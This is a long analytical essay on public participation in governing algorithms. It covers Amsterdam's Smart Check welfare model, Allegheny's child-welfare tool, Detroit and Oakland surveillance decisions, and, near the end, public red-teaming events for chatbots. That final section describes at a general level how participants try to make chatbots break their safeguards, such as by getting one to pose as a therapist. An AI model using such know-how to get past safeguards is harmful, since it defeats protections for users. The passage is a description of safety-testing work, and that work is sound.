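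The council had asked for the project to end, but the city improved its design instead. Changing the variables could not answer the objection about proportionality, because any version would have to score every applicant. Democratic control changed little for another year. The elected city council heard about the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said the councillors were "being informed" and had no vote on it.

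The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had approved the project. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, believes the Participation Council would never have approved it. He told the reporters that there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system and that members feared another scandal.

He may be right, but his reply does little to defend the city. If no version could have satisfied the council, removing variables could not have met its objection, and the city had to decide whether to score people over the opposition of their own representatives. It went ahead, and neither account mentions the city explaining its reasons to the council. Whatever the mood of the meetings, the council's advice was specific enough for engineers to act on part of it.

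### Bias before and during the pilot

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the first model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were wrong.

Whether a model is biased depends on how one counts wrong flags. According to Lighthouse Reports, the first model flagged 53 of every 100 applicants without Dutch nationality, 18 of them wrongly, and 35 of every 100 Dutch applicants, 14 of them wrongly. Measured by wrong flags per 100 applicants, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, 40% of the Dutch and only 33% of the non-Dutch were innocent, so a flag was more likely to be a mistake if the applicant was Dutch. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, an imperfect model generally can't be equal across groups on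 every such measure.

City officials chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged (18 against 14 in the example). They reasoned that a needless investigation is a harm and that every group should bear it equally. That choice is sensible, but it depends on values, and IJmker complained that the city had never set a policy on what it meant by bias.

To close the gap, the team reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. Among cases that had not, it did the opposite. This made non-Western applicants look less risky in the training data, and so to the model, even though nationality was not one of its inputs. The gap by nationality nearly disappeared. The bias against men, which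 the team had not tried to correct, remained, and by another measure the model became less fair to parents.

The city also did something that few governments do, and measured the bias of its own caseworkers.

| Who made the selection | Nationality more likely to get a wrong flag | Sex more likely to get a wrong flag |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western almost twice as likely as Western | Men, by 14% |
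| Reweighted model, in tests | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023, though sources disagree by a month or two about when it began and ended. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Bias reappeared in the opposite direction from the first model's.

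Reweighting can reverse a bias because it fits the correction to one set of past applicants. If the next year's foreign applicants differ from the last year's, the correction can be too large, and the wrong flags then fall more heavily on Dutch applicants. Nobody has shown that this happened in Amsterdam, and Lighthouse Reports found the reversal harder to explain than another fault, which was that the model flagged too many people. It attributed that fault to training files in which more than half the cases deserved investigation. This made the model's cut-off too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised it.

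Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom who was advising the city, had warned officials that the reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall while leaving, say, migrant women worse off, and that they would struggle to detect bias against such combinations of traits. The researcher Hilde Weerts goes further in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, arguing that one can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. If so, only a pilot with real applicants could properly test Smart Check, and that pilot was also the first time the system could harm anyone.

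### Two accounts of the pilot

The city and the journalists describe the pilot's results differently. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the evaluation at the end of 2023 found that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The Pulitzer Center reports that the model flagged more applicants than before and was no better than a caseworker at finding those who deserved to be flagged. Lighthouse Reports agrees that investigations rose while the chance of finding a real problem barely changed. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) focuses on bias, and reports that the model passed its tests after some adjustment but then disproportionately mislabelled certain groups.

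The journalists published better evidence on accuracy than the city did. Openresearch.amsterdam summarises the city's evaluation in a few sentences with no figures. Lighthouse Reports published tables of results, which city staff had calculated by running the reporters' tests on the pilot data. But Lighthouse Reports had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

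The city refers to a fall in the *number* of false positives, which is hard to reconcile with the reporters' findings. It may have meant the *proportion*, which the pilot was intended to lower. Suppose that caseworkers flag 100 people, 50 of them wrongly, while the model flags 150, 72 of them wrongly. The proportion of wrong flags falls from 50% to 48%, but 22 more people face a needless investigation. An official could honestly report the lower proportion as an improvement.

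Neither side had a clean comparison with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center story describes a human reviewing each application alongside the algorithm, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, is closer to the second account. It describes the model labelling each application and an investigator then checking the label. If so, no caseworker independently screened the same 1,600 applications, and both "better than the old method" and "no better than a caseworker" must rest on comparisons with earlier applicants.

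The journalists can be right that the pilot data showed bias, and the city can still be right that it couldn't tell whether the model discriminated. De Koning's summary was that the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. In a hypothetical pilot of 800 men and 800 women, the model might wrongly flag 72 men and 88 women. That is 22% more women than men, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in five even if the model treated the sexes alike. With more wrong flags, the same percentage gap would be stronger evidence of bias.

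The register entry includes none of this and still lists the advantages the city expected before the pilot, including more equal treatment on almost all sensitive characteristics and better selection than staff could manage. The page, last changed in September 2025, marks the algorithm as out of use but does not include the reason.

### Why the alderman stopped it

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs (a member of the city's executive), told the city council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. A council committee received the evaluation in February 2024, councillors questioned the team at a technical session in March, and the council agreed with his decision on 17 April.

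The Participation Council's advice can't have been enough on its own to stop the system, because the city had the advice for twenty months before the halt and built, tested and piloted the system in that time. The official reason for the halt was that the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. It did not include the council's other complaints, which were disproportionate use of data and weak democratic control.

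De Zwart's intervention came much closer to the decision. In early November 2023 he recommended that the city and its council stop using Smart Check, because it would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that its usefulness justified the risk. The alderman gave a similar reason later that month. But de Zwart had also objected before the pilot, and the city had gone ahead. By November the city had the pilot's results, so his argument no longer depended on prediction.

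The people running the project read those results as a reason to continue, so the results did not settle the matter by themselves. De Koning wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and refine the model. Groot Wassink could have chosen either more testing or a halt. Explaining his decision to the council later, he said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties "would have rightly criticized me". Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* likewise reports that officials ended the project as political pressure mounted.

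The municipality of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a draft letter from Groot Wassink to the council, reports that research dated 30 October 2023 had found discrimination and racism within the city's own organisation. The letter does not connect that research with the halt, but the findings probably made a biased algorithm like Smart Check harder to defend.

Six weeks before the halt, the city's executive told the local audit office that a ban on algorithms would be undesirable and unnecessary, and that a well-designed algorithm could be more objective than a caseworker (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023). This letter is about the city's algorithms in general, and it promises that the executive itself would approve high-risk ones in future. Even so, it makes it unlikely that the general case against scoring people had persuaded the executive by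 then. The halt most likely came because the pilot produced a bad result and the alderman did not want to defend it. If the result had been good, the city would probably have kept going, as it had after the council's advice in 2022.

Participation may still deserve some credit for ending the project. The Participation Council had warned in writing about discrimination, so once the bias appeared, the alderman would have had to explain why he had ignored the people affected. That would have made it politically harder to continue. Openresearch.amsterdam makes a similar argument, that the city council's concerns reflected those of the Participation Council and ultimately led to the end of the project.

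But Dutch politicians may have reached similar concerns independently, since they already knew from the childcare scandal that a biased fraud algorithm was dangerous. Minutes showing that the alderman or a councillor relied on the March 2022 advice would be much better evidence, and neither account cites any. The consultation may even have prolonged the project, because a model that left out age and that benefit recipients had helped to improve was easier to present as responsible.

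The council therefore seems to deserve credit for the removal of the variables, but there seems to be no proof that the halt depended on the council. Openresearch.amsterdam concludes that citizen participation "played a crucial role in the development phase". That is defensible for the variables, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the city did what the participants asked.

### The return to caseworkers

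When Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, it went back to a process that the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found this hard to accept and called the halt "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

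This objection is serious, because the caseworkers also fail a test that demands certainty that a process does not discriminate. Van der Vliet accepted the point about the caseworkers and said the council had always called the existing process discriminatory. Opponents of the model also worried that its mistakes would be harder to correct. Henk Kroon, who assists benefit recipients at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, feared that officials would hide behind "digital walls". But the city measured its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model to compare with them.

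It is less clear how the city has used that measurement. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. The alderman's 2024 draft letter says that a second employee checks every decision on an application and that staff can take a course on working without prejudice. Neither safeguard directly addresses the bias the city found, which was in the choice of whom to investigate. An unfinished note in the draft suggests possibly adding a reference to the analysis from the Smart Check pilot.

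The benefit recipients had wanted something other than Smart Check from the start. Van der Vliet and other advocates wished the city had worked on benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, the duty to report every change in circumstances, and officials' distrust of recipients. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. By its own rough estimate, the city had spent €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and IJmker thought the money might have paid for more staff to talk to people in person. The consultation covered the system the city had already chosen to build, so these ideas were never considered as alternatives.

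### The end of the Participation Council

By the time the city council endorsed the halt in April 2024, the Participation Council no longer existed. On 12 December 2023, within weeks of the alderman's announcement, the executive had proposed abolishing it, and the city council agreed on 24 January 2024. The official decision, Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), gives only one reason, that an evaluation had shown the system was not functioning properly. In the meantime, the city would consult organisations representing welfare recipients, without a formal ordinance.

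The decision does not mention Smart Check, and when the executive proposed it, it had just given the council the outcome it wanted, though the dates may still raise the suspicion that the city was getting rid of a critic. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), which sets the rules for the successor body, suggests that the earlier council's members were overworked and perhaps quarrelled. It refers to experience with that council and aims to relieve members of as much work as possible. City staff will keep the minutes, explain policy questions and help write up the advice, and an independent chair will mediate if members fall out. However, one sentence of official explanation leaves plenty of room for other readings.

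The city's executive appoints the new advisory council's six to twelve members. The executive must expressly weigh any advice that arrives on time, normally within six weeks of a request, and may disregard late advice. The ordinance does not require the executive to answer in writing or explain why it rejected advice, whereas the parliament of German-speaking Belgium must do both. The ordinance also bars everyone who served on the old council, including van der Vliet, from joining the new one, on the grounds that other people should get a turn.

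## Child-welfare scoring and police surveillance in three American local governments

Amsterdam's benefit recipients demanded in writing that the city stop Smart Check, and the city kept the demand on file even while it carried on. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, an October 2026 paper by Srijan Pandey and Devansh Saxena of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argues that American officials often leave such demands out when they write up what the public told them. It compares a child-welfare tool that scores families in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh; the Detroit police's use of facial recognition; and a civilian commission in Oakland, California, that reviews surveillance technology before the city council can approve it.

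### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena call the problem the "legibility trap". They borrow from the political scientist James Scott, who argued that states simplify the societies they govern into standard categories to administer them. An agency that has to prove it consulted people simplifies the consultation in the same way, by deciding beforehand what it will record, such as the number of meetings, the groups that came and their questions about privacy. Suppose a father tells a meeting that the county should not score poor families at all. The form has a box for his attendance and perhaps one for "data concerns", but none for a demand not to deploy the system. Anyone who reads the file later will see that the meeting was well attended, but not that he opposed the system.

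This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. On this account, better facilitators wouldn't prevent it, because officials chose the categories before participants arrived. Fuller records wouldn't prevent it either if they kept the same categories, and a checklist of indicators for good participation could easily repeat the mistake.

The evidence is 22 documents, eight from Allegheny and seven each from Detroit and Oakland. Most are official contracts, evaluations, policies and ordinances, with a few items by community groups and journalists. The authors coded each document in five categories:

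- Voice representation: whether members of the public appear in their own words, in paraphrase, as a statistic or not at all.
- Input language: whether the document describes what they contributed as feedback, concern, opposition or refusal.
- Decision language: how the institution justifies what it decided.
- Structural position: whether public views come in the main argument or in an appendix.
- Absence markers: what people demonstrably said elsewhere that the document omits.

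Pandey and Saxena each coded all 22 documents and settled their disagreements by discussion. They do not report how often they agreed, which is normal in their interpretive tradition. A figure would have helped here because most of their disagreements were about how to distinguish input language from absence markers, and the argument depends on judging omissions correctly.

### Allegheny County's family screening tool

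When someone calls Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline to report possible neglect, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on more than 100 factors in records the county already holds, including jail bookings. The version introduced in 2018 estimates the chance that a child will enter foster care within two years. The highest scores trigger an investigation by default, but supervisors can override that default and often do. Under the first version, the county investigated about 61% of those cases.

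The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) lists six meetings about the project. The department held three early ones to collect feedback from "key external stakeholders and funders". It then held three open meetings and invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union.

Pandey and Saxena conclude that the "community" at these meetings consisted of professionals, such as agency staff, service providers, foundations and a family court judge. But their list matches the people interviewed for the evaluation they cite, so it seems to describe the interviewees rather than the audience at the meetings. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018) describes that audience as advocacy groups, service providers, court staff and "consumer groups", which usually means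 organisations of people who use the services. Some parents with experience of the system may therefore have attended. Still, Pandey and Saxena found no affected family named as a participant in any of the 22 documents, so if parents did attend, their contributions can't be identified from those documents.

The discussion was also broader than the paper suggests. Pandey and Saxena describe it as a question about data ownership, and privacy did come up. People asked whether the tool would collect new data on families, and presenters answered that it would use only what the county already owned. But stakeholders also said the tool might maintain or worsen racial and socioeconomic disparities. The presenters replied that, ideally, it would make decisions more consistent and reduce the influence of screeners' implicit biases. That reply compares the tool with existing practice but leaves open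 whether the county should treat signs of poverty as signs of danger to a child, the objection that Pandey and Saxena say the record could not capture.

They take this objection from a study of affected families that Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues published in 2019. That study isn't among their 22 documents, and the Allegheny part of their collection has nothing by a community group, although their method called for one such document per case. They can show that families held this view, but not that anyone raised it at a county meeting and that officials then left it out. Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, two of the 2019 study's five authors, had developed the Allegheny tool, so its designers must have known about the objection by then, whether or not the county's minutes mention it.

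The meetings did help the county's reputation. The family court judge told the evaluators that she lacked the knowledge to examine the algorithm but trusted the people who presented it, and she took the invitation as a sign that the county meant to be transparent. Another outsider said that the presentation had not changed in two years. Hornby Zeller Associates reported positive reactions from external stakeholders, but the firm interviewed only a dozen people after the launch. More than half of them were county staff, and one of the outsiders worked for a foundation that the county had approached for funding.

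The county maintains that feedback from the meetings influenced the project throughout, but its list of questions and answers gives no example. Its documents do give reasons for several particular changes and design choices:

| Design choice | Explanation in the county's documents |
|---|---|
| Scoring families after a hotline call, not at a child's birth | "Discussion and preliminary work", with nobody named |
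| No use of race as a factor | Race did not improve accuracy, and ethics and legal staff supported leaving it out |
| Scores visible only to trained staff who need them | In line with the advice of two outside ethicists |
| No public-benefits data from 2018 | Current data no longer matched the data behind the first model |
| Far fewer mental-health and addiction records from 2018 | The records were unstable over time |
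| No prediction of repeat hotline calls from 2018 | Weak link to serious harm, racial imbalance in calls, and feedback from staff |
| Details of the current allegation added in 2018 | Call screeners asked for them |

The choice to score families only after a call probably mattered most, since it meant that families nobody had reported were not scored. The ethicists also thought it made using data without consent easier to defend. The vague phrase about discussion comes from their review in Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). If civil-liberties groups or parents took part in that discussion, they may deserve credit for a large change, but the records are too poor to show whether they had influence or were refused.

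The county removed public-benefits data for a technical reason and might have kept it if the feeds had stayed stable, so the removal is not good evidence that critics of poverty scoring influenced the decision. People did discuss race at the meetings before the county omitted it, but the county's explanation is that race added nothing to accuracy, so the discussion was at most one cause. The ethicists' influence is clearer. Allegheny County DHS's *Ethical Analysis* (2017) describes how their suggestions shaped staff training.

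The best-documented case of input changing a decision came from employees, the call screeners. The county had at first left the current allegation out of the model, reasoning that screeners could judge it themselves. The screeners asked for it to be included, and the department "yielded" because including it increased the screeners' confidence in the score.

The tool has at times used disability-benefit records and diagnoses such as schizophrenia, and objections about disability reached the authorities through complaints. WESA's *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023), an Associated Press investigation, reported that federal civil-rights lawyers were looking into the tool after receiving several. A Pittsburgh lawyer had filed one for a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. The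 county replied that it was "not aware of any concerns" about these variables from community feedback. Perhaps nobody had raised the matter at its six meetings, or nobody had written it down, but either way the meetings had not alerted officials to an objection serious enough to interest the Justice Department.

Other critics have also gone outside the county's process. The ACLU, one of the groups invited to the open meetings, later requested the county's data and analysed the tool with outside statisticians (ACLU, *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families*). In spring 2026 a federal judge let a disabled couple's lawsuit over the removal of their child proceed, according to NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the tool. The lawsuit is against people rather than the tool, but NCCPR expects the algorithm to be scrutinised if the case goes to trial.

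The county did consult families about a later programme, Hello Baby, which launched in September 2020 and uses a risk model to offer voluntary support to parents of newborns. From 2017 the county asked families, peer-support workers and civil-rights groups how they felt about officials using data to find and contact parents. Allegheny County DHS's *Community Engagement* (2020) credits focus groups and a children's advisory body with shaping how the programme approaches families, whom it hires and how much information it passes to providers. Parents can opt out of the scoring, and in a reply to ethicists, Allegheny County DHS (2020) promised that doing so would not affect any child-welfare case. Because the promise appears in that reply, it is hard to tell whether parents had asked for it.

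This is better participation than the screening tool had. But the county writes that it incorporated "all input", which is hard to believe of a process that included both the ACLU and child-welfare workers. Either nobody asked for anything the county didn't want to do, or someone did and the county left the request out of its summary, as Pandey and Saxena would predict.

### Detroit's facial recognition

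Police in Detroit, a majority-Black city, contracted with DataWorks Plus for facial recognition in 2017, without public input or a council vote. They used the software with Project Green Light, a network of cameras at local businesses that stream video to the police.

In September 2019, after months of protest, the civilian Board of Police Commissioners approved a policy that limited searches with the software to violent crimes and home invasions and prohibited police from running it on live video. The policy restricted how police could use a system they had already had for two years, but it did not reopen the decision to buy it.

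That decision came before the city council in 2020, when the contract was due for renewal. A coalition of civil-rights groups opposed renewal at several hearings, but the council voted on 29 September to extend the contract. Tawana Petty, an organiser, told the council that Detroit was using a racially biased technology against Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate explained his vote by saying that victims of crime "want any and all tools" that might bring justice.

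Pandey and Saxena argue that the council turned Petty's claim about racial surveillance into a preference that it could weigh against other people's preference for safety. Tate's answer does avoid Petty's point. But their source for the exchange is a report by the radio station WDET, so they are interpreting quotations chosen by a journalist, not the council's minutes. They also classify opposition to the renewal as kept in the record and the demand not to deploy as filtered out, although opposing the renewal is very close to demanding that the police stop using the software. The council seems to have understood the demand and voted it down, in which case better categories would not have changed the decision.

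Organisers did better with a law about future purchases. The Community Input Over Government Surveillance ordinance of 2021 requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology. Such a rule would have prevented the police from acquiring facial recognition on their own in 2017. It changes who makes future decisions, and a sponsor gives up more with this kind of concession than with any other.

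However, the ordinance lets police continue or expand surveillance without the usual approval in "exigent circumstances". The police define what counts as an emergency, and the council deals with the matter in closed session. Petty called this a "predictable slippery slope" because repeated extensions could cancel out the rule. The worry is reasonable. Police sometimes need to act before a council can meet, but a short fixed time limit and a definition written by someone else would have met that need with less risk.

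Petty also described herself as "beyond exhausted" after years of organising. Pandey and Saxena treat this as a sign of a separate harm. They argue that people gradually lose their capacity to act politically when officials keep collecting their testimony without responding to its substance. This harm from symbolic participation is plausible and would not show up in adoption rates, but one organiser's remark is thin evidence for it.

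A lawsuit led to a change that the hearings had not. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home in front of his family, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to an image of a man stealing watches from a shop. They held him for about 30 hours. Williams sued in 2021, with the ACLU among his lawyers, and the city settled in June 2024.

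The city paid Williams $300,000 and accepted new rules. Police may not arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition match, or on a witness picking that person from a photo line-up held directly after a match. They need independent evidence linking a suspect to the crime before they hold such a line-up. The settlement also required training on the software's higher error rates for people of colour, and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used the software to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the terms for four years.

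The 2019 policy already barred searches in shoplifting cases, so the protests may have spared other people an arrest like Williams's. But limiting searches by type of crime does little to protect someone whom the software wrongly matches to a robbery. The settlement does cover that person, because it regulates how police move from a match to an arrest, and a judge can enforce it. The 2020 hearings led to neither protection, and the police kept their contract.

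Litigation also had limits. Williams could sue only after the police had jailed him, and his case was about misidentification. Part of Petty's objection was that a majority-Black city was under surveillance that whiter cities had rejected. That objection would apply even if the software never made a mistake, so no ruling on one man's arrest would have addressed it. The policy, the ordinance and the settlement all let the police keep using facial recognition.

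### Oakland's ordinance

Oakland established its Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016, after residents organised against the Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance project at the city's port. A later surveillance ordinance, which the city amended in 2021, gave the commission a fixed place in the approval process:

1. A department that wants a surveillance technology, or a significant new use of one, prepares a policy for its use. The police needed a new policy before they could add private camera feeds to their network, for instance, according to Briefly's *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded*.
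2. The commission reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation.
3. The council considers the recommendation. It may approve the technology only if it determines that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties and civil rights are safeguarded.
4. After approval, the department reports on the technology every year.

The council can't lawfully skip the second step, but it can disagree with the result. Pandey and Saxena emphasize that Allegheny's documents describe community engagement as something the county provides, while the wording of Oakland's ordinance makes the council wait for it before acting. *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (Saxena, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 20 American jurisdictions had passed ordinances like Oakland's by 2021, and that these slowed police purchases.

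The commission has nine volunteer seats, one for each of the seven council districts, one for the at-large councilmember and one for the mayor. Two were vacant in September 2025, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025). The members have had no full-time staff to gather information from city departments.

That weakness led to a lawsuit in 2021, in which the nonprofit Secure Justice alleged that the police and the City Attorney's Office had violated the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had requested. A commission can hardly judge whether a technology's benefits outweigh its costs if the department that wants it controls the evidence. Pandey and Saxena conclude that the problem for Oakland residents had shifted from whether officials would acknowledge opposition to whether they would obey the law. That is still progress, because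 a court can rule on whether officials obeyed the law.

Most of the commission's work is more routine. In April 2026 members discussed a yearly police report on a tool that reveals information about communications but not their content, and asked how much police used it and who authorised that use. The minutes from the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2026) record that the police were to add a statement that they had found no violations of the city's policy, and that a motion to send the report to the council with a favourable recommendation repeated the ordinance's test on benefits and civil liberties. This is a change in wording, which is the easiest kind to make, though it does put the police on record.

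### The licence-plate cameras

In 2025 the police asked to keep and expand their network of nearly 300 licence-plate cameras from Flock Safety, under a contract worth about $2.25 million. News reports that summer had described police in other states searching Flock data for immigration enforcement. This was sensitive because the city limits its cooperation with federal immigration authorities.

The commission voted 4–2 in October to advise against the plan. It was worried about data sharing and had doubts about the vendor, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). The police responded that they had blocked agencies outside California from accessing their Flock data since they began using the cameras.

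Two commissioners resigned in November, and one of them, former chair Brian Hofer, then sued the city (Briefly, *Oakland rejects $2 million contract with surveillance company*; Oakland North, *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract*, 2025). Piedmont Exedra reported that the council's Public Safety Committee split 2–2 on 18 November. The proposal did not advance, which for a few weeks looked like a win for the commission.

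Another committee then fast-tracked the proposal to the full council, which approved it 7–1 on 16 December. Carroll Fife cast the only vote against it. Rowena Brown, who had opposed the plan in committee, voted for it, according to Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025).

The council added conditions to the deal. Particle News' *Oakland council approves two-year Flock deal to expand license plate camera network* reports that the council banned sharing data with immigration authorities or for other states' investigations into reproductive or gender care. Any new data sharing would need two approvals. The council also required quarterly independent audits and a new call for bids within 18 months.

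These conditions closely match the commission's reasons. The sharing bans, double approval and audits address its concern about data, and a new tender gives the city a way to change vendors. The commission probably had some influence on the conditions, since its vote gave wavering councilmembers a formal reason to ask for safeguards. But hundreds of people had protested on the same grounds, a former commissioner was suing, and the committee had deadlocked, so it is hard to separate the commission's influence from these other pressures. The commission had advised rejection, and the council overruled it.

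The city had still not signed the contract by late August 2026, according to Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026). Opponents may welcome the delay, but safeguards that depend on the contract presumably can't bind Flock until the city signs it.

### Testing the four conditions

Pandey and Saxena think Oakland partly escaped the trap because of four conditions: the law established a power to refuse beforehand, the review body was independent of the agency, the agency bore the burden of proof, and reviews took place every year. Their Oakland documents end in 2024, so the camera vote is a useful test of this explanation.

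The council has the power to refuse a purchase. The commission's advice is not binding, although the paper's phrase "binding no" could suggest that the commission can block a purchase. The ordinance requires the council's elected members to vote in public after hearing the objection. In December 2025 they did so and voted yes.

The commission was independent enough to vote against the police, but it had empty seats, no staff and, by November, two fewer members. Even a legally separate commission can depend on the police for most of its information.

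The ordinance's burden of proof did little in practice, though it looks strong in the text. The council has to determine that benefits outweigh costs, but people can disagree indefinitely about how to weigh them. In public comments published by the City of Oakland, one resident cited a study from neighbouring Piedmont in which more than 99% of camera alerts produced no investigative lead. A supporter of the cameras could reply that the remaining alerts solve serious crimes. The council makes the finding itself, so a majority that wants the technology can usually find that the test has been met.

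Yearly review has held up best. The commission was still examining police reports in April 2026, months after it lost the camera vote. But the reports come from the police themselves, and they cover technology already in use, which is harder to cancel than it would have been to refuse.

Pandey and Saxena say that the four conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Oakland's later record supports them on sufficiency, but their case that the conditions are necessary is weaker. They rely mainly on the ordinance's wording to show that Oakland's residents gained real power to constrain surveillance, and they don't describe a single technology that the commission stopped. Allegheny's call screeners also changed a model without any of the four conditions. One could reply that employees have power of their own, and that adding a variable is far easier than stopping a programme. Both points are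 fair, but they narrow the claim that the conditions are necessary.

The community was also divided over the cameras. Flock Safety's *Oakland City Council Votes 7–1 to Continue Contract with Flock* (2025) lists the Oakland branch of the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, and Chinatown business owners among the supporters. Flock had an interest in publicising this support, but Local News Matters also described passionate speakers on both sides. A council that overrules its commission may therefore be siding with part of the public rather than ignoring the public altogether.

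Oakland's website includes residents' written demands to vote no, and the commission's 4–2 vote clearly records dissent. This counts against the paper's finding that official documents systematically omit the input that would most constrain an institution. The finding fits Allegheny fairly well, although even there the full content of the meetings is unknown. In Detroit and Oakland, officials heard the demand to refuse and had enough votes to reject it.

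### Whether three cases are enough

Pandey and Saxena say they chose their three American cases for their differences, not as a representative sample. The trap appeared during procurement in Allegheny and in a full set of public hearings in Detroit, while Oakland partly escaped it. They anticipate the objection that three cases can't support a claim about public institutions in general, and answer that the claim rests on Scott's theory of how states administer complicated societies. They argue that the cases demonstrate that his mechanism operates in AI governance too.

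They also say they would be proved wrong by a single case in which a well-designed participatory process gave a community genuine accountability over a deployed public AI system without any outside legal authority. They found no such case in the literature they reviewed.

The reply justifies studying three cases, since a close comparison can reveal a mechanism that a survey would miss, but it doesn't establish how common the mechanism is. Each case was selected to illustrate a different form of the trap, so finding the trap in all three is not very surprising. The proposed test is also harder to fail than it sounds, because a candidate case can be rejected as not "genuine" accountability. The paper's definition of the trap covers both a record that omits a refusal, as in Allegheny, and a council that hears one and outvotes it, as in Detroit, so almost any lost argument would seem to qualify.

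Researchers could run a better test in the other jurisdictions with surveillance ordinances. They could list every technology that police proposed there over several years, including those police withdrew before a vote, and compare the outcomes with those in similar cities without an ordinance. If the four conditions work mainly by discouraging contentious requests, Oakland's commission has had more influence than its defeat over the cameras suggests.

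## Public red-teaming events in the United States and Singapore

People who join a public red-teaming event look for a system's faults, which is a narrower job than debating whether police should have a technology at all, as residents of Detroit and Oakland did. The format became well known in August 2023, when more than 2,000 people tested chatbots at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Three more exercises followed in late 2024: a national pilot by the US standards institute NIST, a smaller event at the CAMLIS security conference in Virginia, and a challenge that Singapore ran with partners in eight other Asian countries. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence helped run all four. Participants found system failures at each event, but it is much harder to learn what anyone did about them.

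### How an event works

Whom organisers recruit affects the kinds of failure they are likely to find. DEF CON drew on visitors to the convention, and the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report that the nonprofit SeedAI also flew in 220 students from 18 states. NIST opened its pilot to any adult living in the United States. Singapore was looking for cultural stereotypes, so it asked a research institute in each participating country to help find experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology.

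Developers provide their models, and participants usually reach them through a chat window. Participants see roughly what a customer would see, so they can show that a safeguard failed but seldom why. The organisers set the tasks. At DEF CON, a task might be to get a chatbot to pose as a licensed therapist, and contestants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. NIST's pilot used a "capture-the-flag" format, a computer security game in which players score by reaching set goals.

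The scoring rules influence the results. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, from IMDA, the government agency that ran the challenge, explains that the points system encouraged participants to succeed with a single message because single messages are easier to turn into automated tests. It also reports that 86% of the successful attempts took only one message. The models may well have been that easy to provoke, but the scoring also gave participants a reason to be brief.

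Someone then has to judge whether each reply was a failure. Singapore wrote a guide for its annotators and trained them to use it, since people disagree about what is harmful. In NIST's pilot, a separate group of assessors read the conversations. The pilot report, NIST (2025), shows how uncertain this can be. Asked whether an application had broken its rules, the assessors answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and on 111 occasions they couldn't tell. That makes 29% of the definite answers a yes. In the answers that NIST labels "calibrated", the figure was 49 out of 267, or 18%. (Both figures include conversations with ordinary users and scripted tests, so neither is the red teamers' success rate.)

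The organisers keep the conversations and usually pass at least some results to developers and public officials. Crouse (2023) reported in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* that DEF CON's data went to the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus.

### DEF CON, August 2023

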